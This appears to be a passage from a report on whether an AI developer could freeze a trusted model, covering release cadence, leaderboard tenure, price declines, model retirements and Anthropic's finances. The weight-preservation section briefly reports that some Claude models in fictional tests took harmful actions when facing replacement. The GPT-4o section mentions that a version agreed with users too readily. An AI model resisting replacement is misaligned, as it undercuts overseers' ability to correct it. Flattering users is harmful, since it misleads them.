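Releases have sped up most among flagships, the main models in each company's range. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven American and Chinese companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Segreto checked the dates against company announcements and a public timeline. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

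Part of this fall came from new companies entering the market, but the established ones also sped up. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's from 103 to 35. On these figures, the two companies account for about half of the industry's increase since 2024. Segreto points out that developers used to save up improvements for one large annual release and now release them in smaller steps. They can make that switch only once, so the gap may not keep halving.

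SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses a stricter rule that leaves out minor versions, and lists 44 major models from five companies between early 2023 and June 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI sped up steadily, with Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripling and OpenAI's more than doubling. Google's rate was flat until a burst of releases in the spring of 2026, and DeepSeek's was steady. Both SwiftAlerts and Segreto list no frontier model from Meta after April 2025. But both counts are incomplete, because the research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, with a score close to that of Google's best model at the time.

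Broader counts show little or no acceleration in releases over the past year. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) used an AI tool to collect 223 releases by ten developers from an online list, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker. The average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 in 2025. In 2026, however, the list was growing by about 94 releases a year, only 12% more than the 84 in 2025. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the venture investor Tunguz counted about 20 new models a month from the major laboratories in the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and found no upward trend since November 2025.

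| Count | What it includes | Period | Releases per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | Major laboratories' models in the Artificial Analysis catalogue | November 2025 to August 2026 | about 240 | 1.5 days |
| Keenable | Public frontier language models from ten developers | January to July 2026 | about 94 | 4 days |
| Segreto | Flagships from seven developers | January to July 2026 | about 45 | 8 days |
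| SwiftAlerts | Major new models from five developers | July 2025 to June 2026 | 17 | 21 days |

These results are compatible. Tunguz's data begin too late to show the rise that appears in the other counts before November 2025. Since then, companies seem to have released flagships more often, while the total number of new models has grown little. Some of the increase in flagships may be due to labelling, if companies now call releases flagships that they would once have called updates. A developer considering a freeze should pay most attention to the narrower counts, because a rival's new flagship threatens its best model more directly than another small variant does.

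### What drives the pace

Release dates alone cannot show that competition causes this cadence. Segreto writes that any laboratory that slowed down would lose revenue to its rivals within a quarter, but gives no revenue figures. SwiftAlerts tested a different explanation by the management professor Ethan Mollick, that companies speed up when their own AI helps build its successors. Its data fit that explanation, but it acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would explain the data equally well.

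DeepSeek faced the same rivals as Anthropic but did not speed up its releases, and Meta went a year between frontier models. These differences are some evidence against the view that competition forces every company to hurry. However, both companies may have wanted to go faster and been unable to, which a count of releases would not show.

The reason developers release models quickly matters for a freeze. If they do it mainly because they fear one another, an agreement that removed the fear could slow them all down. If it is because research is getting easier, each developer would have to keep choosing not to build models that were becoming cheaper and quicker to make, even if it had no rivals. Better evidence would come from comparing how a company's plans change when a rival launches a model and when a rival stops releasing them.

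### Time in first place

The seven-week figure, which The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, comes from an analysis by Jaeho Lee at Epoch AI. The analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Lee measured the time between each model since March 2023 that outscored all earlier ones and the next model to do so.

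GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Another 16 models had taken the lead by June 2026. Of these 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, and GPT-5 led for 61. GPT-4's long lead partly reflects how far ahead of its rivals it was at launch, so it is a poor guide to how long a developer could expect to lead now.

Leads have not kept getting shorter, however. Using a different index, Keenable found that the running average of the last five gaps between leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

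Many of these changes at the top were also small. Lee counted any increase in score as a new lead. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. The margin of error on a single model's score is larger than that. In June 2026, for example, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points in Epoch's later table. If Epoch had counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have lasted longer.

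In Tunguz's data, gains of at least three points on Artificial Analysis's index came about every three and a half months. A model frozen in first place might therefore lose its ranking within weeks but have a few months before a clearly better one appeared.

The seven-week figure also includes many cases in which a company overtook itself. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place after 96 days to OpenAI's own o1, and in 2025 OpenAI replaced its leading model three times in a row, going from o3 to o3-pro, then GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro. A developer that froze would stop replacing its own models, so it would keep the lead until a rival passed it. If OpenAI had stopped at o1-mini in September 2024, it would have stayed ahead for between 96 and 165 days, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher score by 24 February 2025. A company deciding whether to freeze needs to know how long a competitor would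 take to catch up, and the published median probably underestimates that time.

### Whether progress is speeding up

A company can divide the same improvement among more releases, so a faster cadence does not necessarily mean faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It then repeated the analysis with a straight line between each record-setting model and the next, so that frequent releases would not look like progress.

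Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: a set of mathematics tests, the Epoch index, and the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, showed no acceleration. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and may not extend to other work.

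On this account, progress sped up once, in late 2024, and has been fairly steady since. If the leading model were frozen, it would fall about seven points behind in six months. After seven months, the gap would be about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures cover released models, and the pace inside a company may differ. METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result, published in November 2026, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). That estimate included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate without the newest models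 was 1.7 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

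Infobae also describes the study's weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

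The study covers one company, but it suggests two difficulties for a freeze. Anthropic was accelerating in the same months that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, so a sincere wish for restraint may do little to change a company's behavior. Outsiders could also easily miss the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise unchanged progress. A developer that froze and judged its rivals by their public releases would underestimate how far ahead they were.

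### How closely open-weight models follow

An agreement among the leading companies would not remove competition from open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days these models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

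Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

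These numbers depend on the method. The open-weight models in Epoch's data were on average eight points behind, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch's figure of four months is shorter partly because Epoch treats an open model as level with an older closed one once the difference between them is no longer statistically significant. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one set of benchmarks should not be used to judge all past models, since each benchmark belongs to a particular period. An open model might match last spring's leader on last spring's tests and still do worse on customers' current tasks.

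If the lag stays the same, downloadable models would take roughly three to seven months to match a frontier model frozen today. Most people could not run such a downloadable model themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 needed at least 64 specialised chips, and that the best open model that can run on a single server scored 10 points below the top one. But hosting companies can run the large models and sell access.

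It is harder to predict what happens after the open models catch up, because the lag measures how fast their developers reproduce others' work. In Gan's model of a pause, followers made most of their early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the same is true of open-weight developers, they would slow down as they reached the frozen frontier. They could still pass it, and nobody could recall the models they had released.

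### The falling price of equal performance

A frozen model would also have to compete on price. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and for each score found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They counted the full cost of producing an answer, because a model with a low price per word can be expensive if it writes a lot before answering.

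If a developer kept its price constant while the price of the same performance fell 13-fold a year, a rival would charge about 28% of the developer's price after six months and about 8% after a year.

The price of matching a frozen model could fall even faster if the model was at the frontier. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached that score and by 32% a quarter two years later, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. If the initial rate lasted for six months, rivals could offer equal performance at about 12% of the frozen model's price. One possible explanation, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up. If so, a developer that stopped releasing better models would lose that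 premium and would not earn another.

The developer could still find ways to run its frozen model more cheaply, but the freeze would rule out one common method, training a smaller model that performs as well as the old one. In Epoch's comparison with other technologies, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper a year between 1940 and 2001. If a frozen model's running costs fell at that rate, they would still be about 81% of their original level after six months. Costs might well fall faster today, but the developer would need a 3.6-fold reduction to keep up.

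The 13-fold figure is uncertain. It comes from three years of data, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Emberson and Roodman's method also assumes that customers always move to the cheapest adequate model, though they acknowledge that real customers do not. If every developer froze, including the makers of open-weight models, nobody would be training cheaper models, so prices would drop more slowly and competitors would be much less likely to undercut the trusted model.

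Companies already feel this pressure. In August 2026, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Frontier models have only a small lead over models that run on a home computer, and Epoch AI concluded from this that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It would have to keep developing better models or offer better services around them, and a developer under a freeze could still improve its services.

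Two models with equal benchmark scores can differ in usefulness. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, and high scores may not carry over to real work. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. GPT-6.2 Astra had very high scores when it came out that month, but Mowshowitz found that most user feedback was negative because the model often misjudged what users wanted. A frozen model that people had learned to work with might keep customers even after rivals beat it on both score and price.

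These measurements do not show how many customers would stay with a model that lost its lead. Tunguz found that about 84% of the text processed by the most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, went through models scoring more than 10% below that week's best. This suggests many buyers do not insist on the leading model, but the data exclude traffic on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own services, where customers can use frontier models directly.

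## Evidence from users: how they change models and what happens when one is retired

Customers stop using an AI model either because they prefer a newer one or because the developer has withdrawn it. If customers are eager for each new model, a developer that stops at a trusted one will soon lose them. If many of them switch only because the old model is withdrawn, a freeze would reduce the developer's income less than the release cadence suggests. Two studies published in 2026 offer evidence on this that seems contradictory at first. Scientists moved on from models faster with each year of releases, even when no company could withdraw the old model, while programmers mostly left the old model in their code until after it had stopped working.

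### How long scientists use a model

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. Scientists often cite a model only as background, so counting citations would overstate its use. Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the scientists had used the cited model to produce their results, based on each citing sentence and the text around it. Classifying documents or extracting data counted as adoption, but a passing mention or help with the writing did not. By this test, scientists had adopted a model in 22,504 of the papers.

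In a sample that people had labelled, the classifier found only 58% of the citations that showed adoption and mistakenly counted 6% of the others as adoption. The missed cases lower the totals, but they distort the rise and fall of a model's use only if the classifier missed a larger share of adoptions in some years than in others.

Trišović defines time-to-peak as a model's age when its use is highest, and lifespan as the time its use stays at or above half that peak. She estimated both by fitting a curve, u = a + bt + ct², to the number of papers that adopted the model each year, where t is the model's age. If c is negative, the curve rises to a peak at t = −b/(2c) and then falls. If the peak value is U, the curve stays at or above U/2 for √(2U/|c|) years. For example, a curve that peaks at 100 papers with c = −50 gives a lifespan of two years.

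Use of 57 of the 62 models had risen and then fallen. On average, models released a year later peaked 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, lifespans halve in a little over two and a half years. Use of models from 2019 peaked after about four years, compared with two years for those from 2022 and one and a half for those from 2023. The trend was at least as strong when Trišović accounted for model size.

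Whether a model was open or closed made little difference to its lifespan once she accounted for its release year. Anyone can keep running an open-weight model for as long as they like, so if withdrawals by suppliers were the main cause of shorter lifespans, open models should have lasted noticeably longer. Scientists also have a reason to keep an old model, because switching makes earlier results harder to reproduce. They switched anyway, so most of them probably did so by choice. With only 62 models, though, she could have missed a moderate effect of openness.

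The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the trend. The counts are annual and stop at the end of 2025, so a model from 2023 has at most three. A curve of this kind fits any three points exactly, so the fit can't show whether a peak is real or a chance fluctuation. A model from 2023 also can't yet have peaked at age four. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, which among recent releases removes those that may last longest. When she repeated the analysis without the youngest models, the trend weakened only modestly, so these problems may exaggerate the shortening but are unlikely to have created it.

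Scientists may also be unusual customers, because some study the models themselves and need the latest one, and others may expect reviewers to object to an outdated method. A company that uses a model to sort invoices has neither reason to change. Papers also appear long after the work they describe, so their publication dates don't show exactly when scientists used a model. Because Trišović required three years of data for each model, her sample includes no models released after 2023 and therefore predates developers' present release cadence.

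### What programmers do when a model stops answering

Most business software accesses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The program's code specifies which model to use, and when the developer retires that model, the requests fail. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how programmers respond. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for commits (recorded code changes) that moved a program away from a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had deprecated. The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement notice, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

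Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on nearly everything they checked for, and judged only 62% of the commits to be moves away from a retired model. Many of the others only updated a list of models or some documentation. False matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, so Kim used the researchers' judgements to correct the totals. This raised the share of changes that programmers made after shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The typical change came 39 days after shutdown, although programmers usually had months of warning.

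Kim's summary says these late changes came after the application had started to fail, which overstates the evidence. The two researchers classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to software in use. Another 45% looked like planned changes and mentioned no failure, and 14% were cleanup. Some of these programs may have been idle, or may have stopped using the model earlier. Others failed without anyone noticing, including one that identified breeds and returned "Golden Retriever" every time after the model was retired.

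Programmers who had more notice were less likely to be late, meaning that they changed models after shutdown. Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of changes away from them came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late change by a little over 60%. For example, if 90% would otherwise be late, about 77% would be late with twice the notice.

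But this estimate depends heavily on one case, the closure of OpenAI's Assistants API. OpenAI gave a year's notice, and only about one change in seven came late. The API was a system for building assistants, not a model, and programmers had to rewrite code to replace it, which may have prompted them to plan ahead. Where OpenAI gave about six months' notice of a model's retirement, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%. Longer notice probably helps, but six months is often not enough to get people to act in time.

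The timing of the changes also suggests that deadlines, rather than the appeal of newer models, caused most of them. In the week after each of three Anthropic retirements, programmers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week of the previous two months. Google handled Gemini 2.0 Flash differently. It published an earliest possible shutdown date and later postponed the actual shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Programmers moved away from that model at a fairly steady 23 to 29 changes a week from February to July, with no rush at either date.

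Changing models was usually easy. In 78% of cases the program only sent text to the model and used the reply, and the typical change added six lines of code. Programs built on a fine-tuned model (one the customer had trained further on its own data) made up only 2% of the total, but they typically needed nearly 700 new lines because the extra training does not carry over to a successor. Late changes were no less common in programs designed to make models interchangeable, at 70%. Inattention therefore seems to explain late changes more than difficulty does.

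Few programmers appear to have tested the replacement model. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks that software still does what it did before. A program can thus end up running on a successor whose behaviour its owner has never examined, which undercuts the idea of a trusted model.

### Old software and new projects

Both studies can be right, because they cover different decisions. Each paper in Trišović's data represents a new project for which a scientist had to choose a model. Kim looked at existing software, which keeps calling the same model until somebody changes the code. People seem to pick a recent model when they start a project and then stay with it. Customers therefore drive much of the replacement in new projects, while suppliers drive much of it in existing software.

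A developer that froze could expect to keep many of its existing customers for some time but lose the competition for new ones, which is a serious loss in a growing market. Suppose a developer supplies half of a market of 100 applications and freezes. If it keeps all 50 applications but wins no new ones, and the market doubles in a year, its share falls from 50% to 25%.

The share of all customers who would have stayed with an old model is unknown. Kim's 82% also doesn't measure it, because Kim excluded changes made more than 30 days before a retirement announcement. That leaves out programmers who had upgraded earlier because they wanted something better. For example, if 100 programs use a model, 60 upgrade voluntarily in its first year, and 82% of the remaining 40 change late when the developer retires it, only about 33 of the original 100 stayed to the end.

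The commits also don't show how much money those programs earn the model's developer. A student's abandoned experiment counts as much as a busy commercial service. Paying customers who stay with a model out of inattention are as valuable to its developer as those who stay because they prefer it. But an unused program sends no requests and earns the developer nothing, and companies that spend heavily on AI probably review their choice of model more often than hobbyists do.

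Of the 2,236 commits that named the new model, only 8% switched to another provider, while another 16% kept the first provider and added a second. Programmers who reported a failure were no more likely to switch. Kim concludes that retirement moves customers to a newer model and that the provider loses little business.

The 8% figure measures how many people leave a provider that has kept improving its models, and more would probably leave one that had stopped under a freeze. When a developer retires a model, it normally offers a newer one that a programmer can adopt by changing a name in the code, so the customer gets an upgrade without leaving the company. A developer under a freeze has no upgrade to offer, so a customer who wants a better model has to go elsewhere. The programs that added a second provider could make the move most easily.

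The OpenRouter data from Tunguz suggest that some customers don't want the best model, though Tunguz, as a venture investor, is not disinterested. These customers would presumably tolerate a frozen model's falling rank if its price were low enough. They may also be the quickest to leave when a rival charges less for the same performance, because OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. A frozen developer benefits most from inertia among customers who have built a model into their software and rarely reconsider the choice.

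A new model can also be better on average but worse at the one task a customer needs, which gives that customer a good reason to keep the old one. A single complaint on Google's developer forum fits this pattern. In the thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer regretted losing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because it was the only model that did a particular task reliably. The developer wrote that Gemini 3 Flash got the task wrong about 90% of the time and that Gemini 3.1 would cost too much.

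### Notice periods and the reasons for retirement

A developer can retire a model even if customers want to keep it. In most cases OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised versions, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It may also move faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed the earliest date on which a model might be shut down. Google promises to confirm the exact date in advance but does not say how far ahead.

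| Developer | Minimum notice | A recent case | Reasons the developer has given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API: three months | Reliability, a simpler choice of models, declining use |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days | Computing capacity for new models |
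| Google | An earliest possible date, then unspecified notice | Gemini 4 Argon: two weeks before requests go to a successor | Computing capacity, when it restricted access to Gemini 2.5 |

Customers can't always count on these rules. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027. This was half the notice it promises for generally available models, and it gave no reason. In another forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several developers reported that the model had stopped working for them before the earliest shutdown date Google had listed, and that their applications had gone offline.

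Google now often sends requests for a retired model to its successor instead of letting them fail. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, replaced it eight weeks later with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and began routing the old model's requests to the new one, according to Google's release notes. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model yet, and deprecated it on 1 December. From 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release, all requests for it will go to Gemini 4 Carbon (Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement). Carbon costs the same per word, but it may do more reasoning before it answers, which can raise the bill.

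Routing avoids the failures that Kim found, but it also takes the decision away from the customer. A company that has tested Argon and trusts it will get a different model under the same name unless it acts within two weeks. Usage figures for the newer model will then rise even though nobody chose it.

Anthropic has also been retiring its models sooner. Judging by the dates in their names, the three Claude 3 models from early 2024 remained available for about 17 to 25 months. The 2025 models that Anthropic has already retired lasted 12 to 14 months. For its current models, the company promises only that it won't retire them within a year of release. These periods reflect decisions about supply, but they have shortened, as have the model lifespans that Trišović measured among scientists.

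The most common explanation for retirement is the cost of serving several models at once. Each model needs its own share of the chips that answer requests, so ten lightly used models are harder to run efficiently than one busy model. Anthropic estimated in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. It described retirement as necessary, for now, to release new models and advance the frontier. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users. It promised to keep serving the models until further notice, but about six weeks later it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on 1 December it began routing their requests to newer models.

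OpenAI has put more weight on convenience and demand. In *Deprecations*, it attributed some retirements to declining use, and others to reliability and the wish to make it easier for developers to choose the right model. Of these reasons, only declining use points to customers, and suppliers influence that too. When GPT-5.5 arrived, OpenAI automatically moved all its Enterprise and Edu customers to its newest models, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Administrators could switch some older models back on, but only for a limited time. Most people accept whatever model a service gives them, so an old model's use is low partly because it is no longer the default.

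Some retirement dates don't depend on demand, because the provider sets them before anyone can know how popular the model will be. When Microsoft makes a model generally available through its Azure cloud service, it schedules the model's retirement for 18 months later and plans to close it to new customers after 12 months.

All these explanations come from companies with an interest in how their decisions look. They may have other motives that outsiders would struggle to confirm, such as moving customers to models that earn more. Still, the capacity explanation is plausible, and it is encouraging for a freeze because a developer that trains no successors has no new model to make room for. It could retire its other old models and give their chips to the trusted one. Under rules Google published in May 2026, a stable model on Google Cloud gets a retirement date only after the next stable version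 comes out, so a model without a successor would never get one. Retirement mostly results from the release cadence, and it would put little pressure on a developer that had stopped releasing models.

Retirement may also make new models more profitable to build, because it moves the old model's customers to the successor on a known date, including those who would never have switched by themselves. If a developer let everyone keep the old model, some customers would stay with it. That would reduce the return on training a successor, though probably not by enough to stop a company from training one if it feared losing new customers to a rival.

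### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

The clearest display of demand for an old model came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the widely used GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had become attached to the model. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move certain work, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

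The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more ways to customise their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead. Programmers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose version in January 2027.

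The 0.1% figure understates the real demand for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so free users counted in the total but could not choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Subscribers also had to select the model themselves, since it was no longer the default. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

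But at least 98% of subscribers in that example were using something else on any given day. The episode is good evidence that some customers value a particular model's manner enough to fight for it, but not that most would choose an old model over a new one. The protests influenced the design of GPT-4o's successors more than its retirement. OpenAI used the complaints to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, then cited those improvements as a reason to withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after removing GPT-4o, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

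GPT-4o is also an awkward example for supporters of a freeze because a popular model isn't necessarily trustworthy. Customers might want to keep a model that fails safety tests, or ignore one that passes them. Critics had faulted one version of GPT-4o for agreeing with users too readily, which seems to have been part of its appeal.

Demand of this kind would still help a developer keep customers during a freeze. But the GPT-4o subscribers asked only for continued access to the old model, which OpenAI could have given them while training GPT-6.

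### Preserving old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that users become attached to particular models, that researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and that some Claude models in fictional tests had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. It now interviews models before retirement and records their stated preferences.

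Preserving a retired model does not necessarily keep it available to users. Storing weights costs much less than keeping chips ready to run them, and Anthropic has promised only storage for most of its retired models. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to programmers on request. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose this model because users and staff were especially fond of its character, and because it had been Anthropic's most aligned model when it came out. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. Some OpenAI customers may be able to pay for dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

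Keeping a retired model's weights makes a later freeze easier. If a successor turns out to be less trustworthy than its predecessor, the developer can go back to the old model. Without the weights, it would have to train again and might get a model that behaves differently. Even with the weights, the developer would need to find chips for the old model and restore the filters and monitoring around it, and customers would have to change their software a second time.

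Keeping an old model does not stop work on a new one, however. Storing its weights does not limit training, and income from it can help pay for its successor. Anthropic's list of models includes 16 released in 2026, after it made its promise, counting paired versions such as Fable and Mythos separately. Serving old models uses chips that could otherwise run or train new ones, so a duty to keep every model available might slow a developer a little. But if the developer decides how many old models to serve, it can limit the number whenever they get in the way of the next release.

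## Company accounts: what a freeze would cost and save

A developer that stops training new models saves the cost of developing them. If its rivals stop too, it could earn more for a time, because it would keep most of its customers. If it stops alone, it risks losing revenue. Either way, it would still owe large sums for computing power, which developers book years in advance.

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic. On 26 October 2026 it released its Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November.

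### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic nearly covers its operating costs while training new models. From January to September 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and had operating expenses of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Computing and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of those expenses. The company's net loss was $104 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors hold notes they can convert into shares, and those notes gained value as the company's value rose.

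The figures were very different a year earlier. In the table below, the 2025 revenue and loss come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The 2025 computing costs come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives computing costs for the first half of 2026. The third-quarter computing costs and the other expenses were calculated by subtraction.

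| $ billion | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 7.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Other operating expenses | 5.3 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributes the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term commitments (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and a developer under a freeze could presumably give it up first. It made up about half of the quarter's computing bill. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion on the same revenue. The real saving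 would be smaller, because some of those chips were probably serving customers.

### How much revenue depends on new models

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports. It also warns that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors without similar constraints. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company expects such measures might affect revenue growth. These warnings show that Anthropic regards slower progress as a commercial cost, but they don't show how likely the losses are, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company would slow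 down only if the rest of the industry did too.

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to a figure from its filing reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). Rapid growth alone could account for most of that share, so it is weaker evidence against a freeze than it seems. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. If customers had kept spending the first quarter's amount on the models they already used, and only the additional spending had gone to newer ones, the newer models would still have brought in 72% of third-quarter revenue. Model retirements and changes to the default model could explain part of the remainder.

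The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence that existing customers would abandon a frozen model, but better evidence that the developer would miss out on growth, since Anthropic also reports that each new version of Claude has boosted sales. Much of that growth comes from existing customers. The Indian Express reports that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900. If the model were frozen, such customers might keep their old applications on it but take their additional spending to a rival.

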